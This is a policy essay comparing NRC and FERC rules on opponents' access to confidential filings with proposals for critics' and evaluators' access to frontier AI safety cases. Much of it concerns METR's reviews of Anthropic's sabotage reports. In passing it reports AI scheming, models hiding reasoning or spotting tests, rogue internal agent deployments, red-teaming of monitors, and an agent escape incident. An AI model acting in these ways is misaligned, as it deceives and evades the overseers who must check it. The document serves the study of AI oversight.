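People who learn of a case late may also have difficulty. According to the Energy Bar Association's *FERC Practice* (2018), FERC announced in February 2018 that it would be less lenient about late interventions in natural gas cases. The following month it considered a motion that the Delaware Riverkeeper Network, an environmental group, had filed about five weeks after the deadline. The group said it had filed on the day it learned of the application. FERC did not find this persuasive and admitted the group only because the stricter policy did not yet apply to the case. The rules on access refer to anyone who has filed a motion to intervene and do not specify that the motion must be on time, but a late motion would give the company an obvious reason to object.

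The 2016 order widened this procedure by ending an exception for certain documents about liquefied natural gas. It did not adopt public interest groups' proposal that a single request should release all of a company's CEII.

### Access in a trial-type hearing

FERC sends some disputes to a trial-like hearing, with witnesses and cross-examination. An administrative law judge presides, and the judge's protective order replaces the agreement that the company would otherwise propose. The Energy Bar Association notes that if a case has a settlement judge but no presiding judge, parties send their motions for a protective order to the Chief Judge.

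FERC publishes a model protective order, so parties do not have to draft one from scratch. It updated the model's terminology in November 2016 (FERC, *Revisions to Model Protective Order and Updated Procedure for Submission*, 2016) and added provisions for oil pipeline cases in July 2017. The terms below come from the November 2016 text.

FERC's *Model Protective Order* gives access to "reviewing representatives", who include the parties' lawyers and the lawyers' assistants, outside experts hired for the case, FERC's trial staff, and employees with significant responsibility for the case. To add anyone else, a party must get the agreement of the company that produced the material or ask the judge. Before a representative sees anything, the company's lawyers receive a copy of that person's signed non-disclosure certificate.

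The model protective order discourages companies from marking too much commercial information as secret. If another party disputes a marking in writing, the protection ends after five business days unless the company files a motion, supported by affidavits, to keep it. The company has the burden of proof. If the judge rules against it, the material stays protected for three more business days, and for another seven if the company appeals.

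These provisions do not apply to CEII, which stays protected unless a party persuades the CEII Coordinator to lift the designation. The judge therefore cannot decide whether information was wrongly marked as CEII. Under a similar rule for AI safety cases, a developer would have to promptly defend redacting its training costs, but a specialist would decide whether a monitor's weaknesses should stay redacted.

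### What recipients agree to

People who get CEII from the Coordinator usually sign FERC's *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information General Non-Disclosure Agreement*. People in a trial-type hearing sign a shorter certificate that binds them to the judge's protective order. The two sets of terms are similar but differ in how recipients may use what they learn.

**Permitted uses.** Under the general agreement, a recipient may use CEII only for the purpose given in the request, but may draw on it to advise others if they don't disclose it. If the university engineer requested it for research, they could probably publish conclusions that did not reveal protected details. The model order is stricter because it covers both the restricted documents and information obtained from them, and allows both to be used only where necessary for the proceeding. An expert who read the same study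 for the conservation group could include those conclusions in sealed testimony but would need permission to use them in an article.

Both documents let people make copies and take notes. Copies carry the same restrictions as the originals, and so do notes that reveal protected information.

Someone who has signed the general agreement may discuss CEII only with people approved to receive the same material, and can ask the Coordinator who those people are. Under the model order, reviewing representatives who have signed the certificate may share material with each other if they need it for their work on the case. A lawyer's secretaries and paralegals do not have to sign if the lawyer has signed and supervises them.

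**Storage and breaches.** In 2016 FERC declined to define a "secure place" for keeping CEII, saying the meaning was well understood. The general agreement now calls for industry standards such as those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Recipients must report a breach within two business days and explain their response within five. FERC may audit recipients.

Under the general agreement, FERC can demand at any time that a recipient return or destroy CEII within 15 days. The model order also sets a 15-day deadline, but the company makes the demand, and can do so only after the case and any court review have ended. Both let people keep their notes if they store them securely. The model order also lets parties keep filings, transcripts and exhibits that contain restricted material.

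**Sanctions.** Someone who breaks the general agreement may lose the right to appear before FERC and may face civil penalties or a criminal fine of up to $25,000 a day for each offence. In the 2016 rulemaking, trade associations asked FERC to let companies enforce the agreements themselves, but FERC thought its own powers were enough. Breaking the model order counts as violating a Commission order, and the company keeps its right to seek other legal remedies.

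The model order lets people who market energy, or who supervise or advise energy marketers, read restricted material, but forbids them to use it to give any party, or any party's competitor, a commercial advantage. This is weaker than denying them access, because someone who has learned a rival's costs can hardly forget them when setting a price. AI developers would probably want a stricter rule, since many of the people best able to judge a safety case work for their competitors or might do so later.

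FERC has separate agreements for consultants, state employees and journalists. Consultants may use CEII to advise clients but may show it only to clients who are also approved. State employees receive it on loan and must return it before leaving their jobs. FERC strongly encourages journalists to consult its lawyers before publishing a story that uses CEII. They do not have to submit the story for approval, but they may not reveal the protected details.

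### How FERC's system compares with the NRC's

| | NRC | FERC: CEII Coordinator | FERC: request to the company | FERC: trial-type hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | Someone likely to have standing | Anyone with a particular need | A participant, or someone who has moved to intervene | A party's reviewing representatives |
| What they must show | Why public versions are not enough; for SGI, also a need to know and technical competence | A detailed statement of need | Their status in the case | A role in the case that requires the material |
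| Background check | For SGI | Verification when FERC sees a need | None in the rules | None in the model order |
| Who supplies the document | NRC staff | FERC | The company | Usually the party that produced it |
| Who settles disputes | A judge, then the Commission | FERC's General Counsel, then a court | FERC or another authorised decision-maker | The judge; the Coordinator decides whether material is CEII |
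| Target time | Draft protective order by day 40 for SUNSI or day 190 for SGI | Normally 20 working days, but not binding | Five business days for CEII if nobody objects | Set by the judge |

FERC's process is faster than the NRC's when the company cooperates, mainly because the company already has the complete document and does not have to judge whether the requester needs it. The NRC's staff have to assess each request and seek a protective order even if nobody objects.

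However, the information the two agencies protect sometimes differs in how dangerous it is. SGI can include details of how guards protect a reactor, while much of the material companies exchange in FERC cases is commercial. FERC's short deadline would be easier to defend for an AI developer's business secrets than for a list of prompts that defeat its safeguards.

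## The case for giving vetted critics access to frontier AI safety cases

The NRC and FERC both let opponents of an application read parts of it that the public cannot. The argument for doing the same with frontier AI is that developers write the safety cases for models they want to release, so a safety case is persuasive only if someone with a motive to find its flaws has seen the evidence. Developers cannot safely publish all of that evidence, but they could show it to critics under similar restrictions. If critics had a legal right to see it, they would not depend on the developer's goodwill.

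Nobody appears to have published this argument as a whole or proposed an NRC-style protective order for AI. The argument has to be put together from work written mostly with auditors in mind.

### Why a safety case needs an opponent

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, worry that developers will reason towards the conclusion they want, which they can do without being dishonest. For example, a team that expects its model to be bad at hacking may test it on tasks that don't reveal its skills. The paper proposes that the developer argue as strongly as it can for safety while "dialectical opponents" look for gaps. It compares this to a criminal trial, where the defence lawyer's bias is acceptable because the prosecutor is biased the other way.

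They suggest three rounds of criticism: by the team that wrote the case, by colleagues who did not work on it, and by outsiders such as evaluation organisations, government agencies or independent researchers. In their best example, outside reviewers of a missile defence system discovered that it might launch by accident. One participant partly credited the reviewers' lack of a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe. This is a single anecdote, but it fits what psychologists know about confirmation bias.

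*Safety Cases* (2024) comes closer to giving opponents a formal role. It draws on Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft. The inquiry recommended replacing safety cases with "risk cases" so that assessors would focus on what could go wrong. *Safety Cases* proposes using both. A group of outside experts would write a risk case against the AI system, the two sides would respond to each other several times, and a regulator would then decide, in effect putting the system "on trial". The regulator could pay for the opposing experts, so that at least as much expert effort went into attacking the system as defending it. The proposal leaves open how these experts would obtain confidential evidence.

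A recent review shows what hostile readers can find in a safety case. Google DeepMind had published a case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both stealth matching that of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. Its tests suggested that Gemini had neither. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months.

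The reviewers found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", and they found counterexamples to its claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Neither incident required stealth. The reviewers concluded that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to narrow claims about how Gemini did on those tests, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in deployment.

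The reviewers did all this from published documents, so their work is better evidence for the value of hostile reading than for the value of restricted access. But the public text left some of their questions unanswered. They could not tell whether the case covered the model alone or also its tools and long-term memory, whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or what oversight applied. They recommended that developers disclose when they are withholding evidence, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted external reviewers under controlled access. They did not propose that a reviewer whom the developer distrusts should be able to insist on seeing it.

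### Auditors, researchers and opponents

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, make the fullest case for showing outsiders confidential material. They argue that publication alone cannot justify trust, because many important details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. Under their proposal, auditors would see model internals, training processes and governance records, and would interview staff. Part of the audit team might read the most sensitive items on site under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement, or an AI system might summarise material that the company could not share directly. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator would get the full report.

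Auditors must treat both sides impartially and usually gain access through a contract with the company they are checking. An intervenor, by contrast, wants a particular result, chooses its own objections, and can gain access even if the company protests. Brundage and colleagues try to protect auditors' independence with financial disclosure, cooling-off periods between industry and audit jobs, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. These measures should produce better auditors, but they would not give hostile experts access.

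In a September letter, the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, also called for evaluators to have the same access as a company's internal assessors, a channel to the board, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). The forum also wanted each developer to admit evaluators with different perspectives, which could in principle include a sceptic. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) had recommended a structured programme for researchers, run through an independent intermediary. That would be closer to a right of access if the intermediary, rather than the developer, chose the researchers.

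Access by invitation can be very narrow. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

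Developers have also tried to influence what evaluators publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their editorial independence days later. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over publication. The companies reasonably feared that evaluators working on their premises might carry secrets to rivals, but a developer that both picks its reviewers and negotiates what they may publish has much influence over the result.

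Under rules like the NRC's, critics would choose their own questions and a judge would settle disputes over access. Even if critics had a right to see documents, the developer would still control what it wrote down. METR's assessment of Anthropic's sabotage report changed partly because of answers to METR's questions, so critics would probably need a right to ask questions as well.

### Vetted researchers under the EU's Digital Services Act

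The nearest precedent in the technology industry is Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's 2022 law on online platforms. It entitles approved researchers to non-public data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Researchers do not have to show that the platform has harmed them, so an expert with no personal stake can qualify more easily than under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's test for access.

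According to the European Commission (2025), researchers applying for data must also belong to a research institution, study systemic risks or the measures against them, request only necessary and proportionate data, keep the data secure, and publish their results free of charge. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, adds in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* that applicants must first consider whether public data would be enough. People seeking SUNSI from the NRC face much the same question.

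A national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator of the country where the platform is established, makes the decision. The coordinator also sets the "access modalities", the conditions under which the researcher sees the data. Under the European Commission's detailed rules, platforms should publish the modalities they suggest, and the coordinator can take these into account. A platform cannot simply refuse access, but the act lets it ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken the security of its service. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the detailed rules also include a mediation procedure.

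The early results are discouraging. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) is an account by researchers who applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. They filed with the Dutch regulator, but Ireland's made the decision because TikTok is based there. It rejected the application on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days. The researchers failed five of seven criteria: they had not proved their vetted status, shown enough independence from commercial interests, demonstrated adequate security, justified the data and periods they wanted, or explained what they would publish. These seem to be mostly gaps in the paperwork, and a second attempt might well do better.

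*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported, citing a Commission official, that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May 2026 and that no researcher had yet obtained access. The official said the process was improving, though seven months had passed since the portal opened. The law had removed the platforms' veto, but researchers still had to wait for regulators who were learning the job.

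Article 40 of the Digital Services Act now applies to a frontier developer. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. The label is odd, but Bruns (2026) notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* that the act has no separate category for large AI platforms. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that OpenAI has until the end of December to comply with the additional duties, which include giving vetted researchers access to data.

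The systemic risks in the act include illegal content and threats to minors, health, elections and public security. A study of how ChatGPT answers suicidal teenagers would easily fit these categories, but a request for OpenAI's evidence that its models will not sabotage the company's research would be much harder to fit. A researcher whose request was granted would get data and a duty to publish, but no hearing in which to argue that OpenAI should withdraw a model.

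### What a critic might read

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Developers could usually publish the objectives, the scope and most of the argument. Disputes over disclosure would mainly concern the evidence, some of which would do far more damage than the rest if leaked.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), which is about a company's own auditors rather than outside critics, warns that access to model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) or training pipelines creates its own risks. Governance information is less sensitive because much of it is public or nearly so, though internal documents could hurt a company's reputation.

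One way of adapting the NRC and FERC rules would look like this:

| Material | How a critic might read it | Nearest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives, scope and main steps of the argument | In full, normally in public | FERC's requirement to file a redacted public version |
| Number of tests, scoring methods, failed tests | In full, after signing an agreement | NRC access to SUNSI |
| Training methods and costs | In full, after signing, unless the critic works for a competitor | FERC's model protective order, with a stricter rule on rivals |
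| Gaps in monitoring, prompts that defeat safeguards | In a secure room, after a background check | NRC access to SGI |
| Detailed steps towards a weapon | In summary, with a cleared specialist confirming that the summary is fair | NRC staff's power to redact what a reader does not need |
| Model weights | Not at all; supervised tests instead | None |

Such a scheme could have helped the reviewers of DeepMind's case. They could have asked what "internal deployment" meant, including which teams used Gemini and with what tools, and read the answer after signing an agreement. They would have had to visit a secure room to learn how DeepMind monitored those teams' use of the model. They could then have published their verdict on the monitoring and kept its details confidential.

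The last row of the table has no counterpart at the NRC or FERC because the evidence about an AI model consists largely of its behaviour, which a critic may want to test directly. Experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest that what a critic needs for such tests depends on the task. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how much of a model's internals the auditors could see, how many queries they could make and how much computing capacity they had. Extra queries and computing capacity helped more than access to internals when the auditors had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups, but access to internals was decisive when they had to catch a developer that had substituted the model's response to a different input.

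The models in those two experiments were simple classifiers, so the results may not carry over to frontier systems. But the second task resembles the situation of a critic who suspects that the developer's evidence is misleading. Such a critic might learn little from documents that the developer had prepared.

### How far the comparison with reactors holds

A reactor's design basis is the set of conditions and accidents that the plant must be able to withstand. It changes slowly, and detailed regulations and engineering standards govern how an applicant shows that the plant meets it. An NRC intervenor can therefore argue that a particular calculation breaks a particular rule. Standards for cars and aircraft software similarly set how much rigour each level of risk requires. Barrett, Fox and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no such standard, so developers must decide for themselves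 how much assurance is enough.

The methods are contested too. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, is a common way to look for dangers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, caution that its results depend on who the testers are, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model has. A test that finds no danger does not show that the danger is low. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists research on safety cases for alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) and finds that none of the work it cites had been formally peer reviewed.

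Doubt about one component can substantially lower confidence in a whole safety case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues considered a fragment of a case that a model posed no unacceptable hacking risk, in which all seven components had to hold. If the components are independent, 95% confidence in the fragment requires about 99.3% confidence in each, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. If a critic reduced confidence in one component to 80%, confidence in the fragment would fall to about 77%. A complete safety case has many more components, although separate lines of evidence for the same claim could make it less fragile.

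This makes it hard to copy the NRC's rules. A judge would have no technical standard for deciding whether a contention about an AI safety case raised a genuine and material dispute. The judge might admit nearly every contention because any doubt could matter, or reject nearly all of them because none showed that the developer had broken a rule. The AI system in dispute would also keep changing. Brundage and colleagues warn that updates to a model or its surrounding software can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

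Supporters of access have a good reply to part of this objection. Who examines a safety case matters much more when the case rests on a judgement about whether tests would reveal a hidden ability. If regulations specify the thickness of a wall, the agency's staff can measure it, and an opponent may have little to add. Critics can also use the developer's own argument in place of some of the missing standards. For example, DeepMind claimed that severe harm requires exceptional stealth, and its critics cited Knight Capital in response without relying on any regulation. *Safety Cases* proposes that regulators publish guidelines for assessing such arguments and turn them into firm standards where they can. Regulators would learn which guidelines they needed from disputes with well-informed opponents.

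The reply is weaker on how disputes would end. The courtroom comparison depends on a judge who can rule against the stronger side and on a rule about who must prove what. A US developer currently decides for itself whether its safety case is good enough to release a model. A critic with full access could prove that a key step was wrong, and the developer could still release the model. For the analogy to hold, Congress or a state would have to give the critic the right to read the safety case and give someone the power to act on the critic's evidence.

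## The case for confidential review by evaluators the developer accepts

Outsiders have already read confidential parts of several frontier AI safety cases, although no law entitled them to. They signed an agreement with the developer, read what it was willing to show them, asked questions, and published their assessment. Supporters think this gives independent reviewers more information than a legal right of access would, because companies tell more to people they trust.

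### Why trust might open more doors than a legal right

Anthropic gave a developer's reasons for confidential review in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). It wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is dangerous or commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions, and it hopes they will come to understand its systems as well as it does.

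Intervenors in NRC proceedings get particular documents after showing that they need them, and the applicant's lawyers have little reason to volunteer more. By contrast, a reviewer on good terms with the company can ask an engineer what a number means, learn that nobody has checked it, and ask for a check. The reviewer can also start while the company is still drafting its safety case, when mistakes are easy to fix. The company also does not have to give a list of its weakest safeguards to someone who wants to embarrass it.

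The reviewers still have to keep secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

On a stricter view, only government testers should see the most dangerous material, such as detailed steps towards a weapon, and even trusted non-profits should not. Officials can hold security clearances, work in secure buildings and face prosecution for leaks, and they have no product to sell. Governments already do some of this testing. METR noted that Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. METR itself has suggested something milder. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* reports that METR proposed tiers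 of disclosure in which companies might share information with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

The strict view is most persuasive for weapons information, which is a small part of most safety cases. It is much less persuasive for a staff survey or an estimate of training costs, where a leak would mainly hurt the company. Government testers may also be unable to explain their conclusions in public, so readers would have to trust officials instead of the developer.

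### METR's review of the 2025 pilot report

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic drafted a pilot report on whether two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, might sabotage the organisations that used them. It sent METR a draft on 20 August, more than two months before publication. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared:

- the full report, with its proposed redactions
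- a draft critique by its own stress-testing team
- sample data from its tests of the models' behaviour
- the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 had not crossed an internal threshold for autonomy

METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its assessment would depend on, and asked the company to confirm or correct each one. For example, it asked whether Anthropic knew of any reason the model's written reasoning might look misleadingly innocent. METR could not publish the answers, but it tried to check them by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact other employees privately. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but the check was weak because it had interviewed only one person by the time it published.

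In one of its answers, Anthropic had said that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for what it writes may learn to hide its reasons. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A critic with only the documents would probably not have found the problem, since Anthropic itself had not yet found it.

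Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered what kind of information the company had removed, whether its public reasons were sound, whether it had balanced them fairly against the public's interest, and whether the redacted text affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions small, clearly marked and, on balance, justified.

METR asked Anthropic to summarise some of the redacted evidence, which concerned how the company had ruled out a dramatic difference in ability between certain models. These were the only redactions METR considered material to its assessment. Readers of the final report learned that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used for training, which METR could not directly verify.

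METR's main disagreement was about what the tests could show. It thought Opus 4 might be able to pursue bad aims without writing down any reasoning about them, and might recognise when it was being tested, which would make good behaviour during testing less reassuring. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. After Anthropic addressed many of METR's points, the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues.

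Anthropic read METR's review before publication and did not change it. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company's team largely agreed with its reviewers but did not endorse every concern. The team published without waiting to resolve the remaining disagreements.

### The reviews of March and May 2026

METR's next review, of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, was quicker. METR received the unredacted report on 11 February 2026, sent Anthropic draft comments on 25 February, and got a revised report on 3 March. It posted its review (METR, 2026) on 12 March, 29 days after the date of the first version. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

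METR judged whether the five redactions were reasonable and also checked the reason Anthropic gave for each. It found that one passage withheld to protect intellectual property contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. For another passage, withheld for public safety, METR thought Anthropic should also have cited operational security. These corrections are small, but only someone with access to the passages could have made them.

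METR again doubted that the tests of the model's behaviour were sensitive enough. It also thought Anthropic had very little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do on its own. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none of them believed the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five had initially said this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after the company followed up. It worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

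Anthropic's revision resolved two of the significant issues METR raised and six minor ones. METR published reviews of both versions and recommended reading its review of the original, which shows the problems Anthropic later fixed.

METR discussed the survey again in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), posted on 8 May. In that section, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The section had no redactions for METR to assess. METR used material from its March review, including the five redacted passages and the answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic also gave it a confidential supplement with the survey questions and details of the follow-up.

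The supplement exposed weaknesses in the survey. The lowest probability that employees could choose was "<50%", so someone who thought there was a 40% chance that the model could soon replace a researcher would have counted as evidence that it could not. METR (2026) reported that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted that person as a "no". METR had missed this in March, when it wrote that all five had changed their answers. It found the error only when it returned to the survey with more information, which is an advantage of a continuing relationship over a single request for documents.

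METR judged the evidence in the report inadequate and would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion mainly because of its own tests of the model and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that the model had automated any of the relevant fields.

### A joint review of four companies

METR also tried confidential review on several developers at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small ones but could not make them highly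 robust against the companies' countermeasures.

The report begins by stating that, except where METR explicitly noted otherwise, no company had redacted additional information important to the report's conclusions. Even one sentence like this is useful, because readers of a typical developer's report cannot tell whether the missing evidence matters.

METR acknowledged how much the sentence left out. It disclosed redactions only if it considered them highly relevant, a subjective judgement, and some interesting supporting details were removed without any note. Companies could also silently withdraw from the project at any point before they approved the release of their information. METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it considered "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

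### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. They received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic encouraged its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The company compared the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face.

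Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications under the new terms. It can require redactions only for information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, provided it does not reveal the removed information. These terms appear in a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, which quotes Anthropic's announcement.

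OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already allowed outsiders to attack their defences. According to METR's *Updates* page, a METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems for a report in March. Another METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did the same with OpenAI's monitoring system for a report in October. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. A developer seems very unlikely to volunteer three weeks of this kind of access to a group that is trying to block its next model.

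### The November assessment

The deepest access so far also led to the heaviest redactions. Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's research for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with researchers who could explain them. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

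METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR used its right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even so, it thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on commercial grounds.

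In March METR had found that the redacted passages had little influence on its conclusions, but this is evidently not true of every report. The subject probably explains the difference. The pace of a company's research is itself a commercial secret, whereas a safety argument can often be supported without the few technical details that a rival would want.

Access helped METR find a gap between what Anthropic told the public and what it believed privately. As Brinsa reports, the company said in its public August 2026 risk report that AI had significantly sped up its research, but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, its central estimate was just below a doubling, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative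 to the public than "less than two".

### Whether anyone reviewed the August report

When the August report came out, Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, had the authority to request an external review but had not used it. He thought it should do so next time, at a minimum. The trust may still not have used that authority, but METR, an outside reviewer, has since published reviews of two sections of the report. Its review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings came out on 20 October, and its review of the section on automated research on 5 November.

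The November review also shows why a second opinion was worth having. METR read the private version for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this conclusion almost four months after 15 July.

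### Who controls what the public reads

The agreements have given developers quite different powers over publication:

| Arrangement | What the developer may remove | Power to delay or stop publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of October 2025 | Confidential information; Anthropic removed nothing | Anthropic read the review first, on an informal understanding that it was checking for leaks and not approving conclusions |
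| METR's reviews of March and May 2026 | Sensitive information; METR could say that a redaction had happened | Anthropic had a general veto |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Any non-public information about the company | No right to approve the report, but a company could withdraw silently beforehand |
| METR's assessment of November 2026 | Any non-public information; METR could say whether its findings depended on it | METR kept control of its conclusions |
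| METR staff at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance; METR can say whether the redaction was justified | No veto |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, announced November 2026 | Confidential information | OpenAI can ask for a delay |

Reviewers have gained a good deal of freedom since the spring. METR said in both March and May that it wanted to limit Anthropic's review to redactions and end the company's general veto, and the October terms did both. Anthropic could still remove anything non-public from the November assessment, perhaps because the work had begun in August, before the company announced the narrower terms.

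A veto matters even if the company never uses it. Anthropic asked for only one change to METR's March review, and METR rephrased a minor point about training in response. Anthropic asked for no changes in May. But in all of its reviews from October 2025 to May 2026, METR accepted the company's overall conclusion about risk. That may be because the risk was low, but readers cannot entirely rule out that a harsher verdict would have stayed private, or that METR wrote more gently because it knew about the veto.

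Throughout the March and May reviews, Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that it was working on them. If the company had blocked one, people could have asked what happened to it. The Frontier Risk Report lacked this safeguard, so a fifth company could have taken part and left without the public knowing.

### Objections and the evaluators' replies

Developers choose who reviews them. If neither Anthropic nor OpenAI invites a qualified sceptic, that person has no one to appeal to, while someone refused access at the NRC can go to a judge. The developer also influences what its chosen reviewers can examine. Anthropic could decline individual requests during the autumn assessment. METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models, though it had not asked to. OpenAI's assessors have to agree the scope of their work with the company.

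The developer can also end the relationship. METR acknowledged in the Frontier Risk Report that it depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced both the silent exit option and how readily it challenged redactions. A commenter on METR's post said that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluator. That was probably true in early 2026, but it may be less true now that both companies have publicly promised independent assessment and would have to explain why they had dismissed the assessors.

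Some critics see a conflict of interest and point to the record of the auditing industry, where companies pay the firms that check their accounts. 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that these critics want stronger government regulation. METR's best reply is its independent funding. The same report says that Anthropic does not pay METR, which accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees and gets its money from individuals, charities and government bodies. In August 2026 METR reported commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, so it does not need a developer's money to survive. Even so, it needs developers' cooperation to do this kind of work.

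No one has to answer the reviewers' criticism, either. Anthropic has often responded anyway, by correcting its reports and supplying missing evidence. But METR's most serious criticism in May was that Anthropic's evidence did not support its conclusion, and the company had no duty to produce better evidence or to restrict the model until it had done so. By contrast, an NRC applicant facing an admitted contention has to defend its application before a board that can rule against it.

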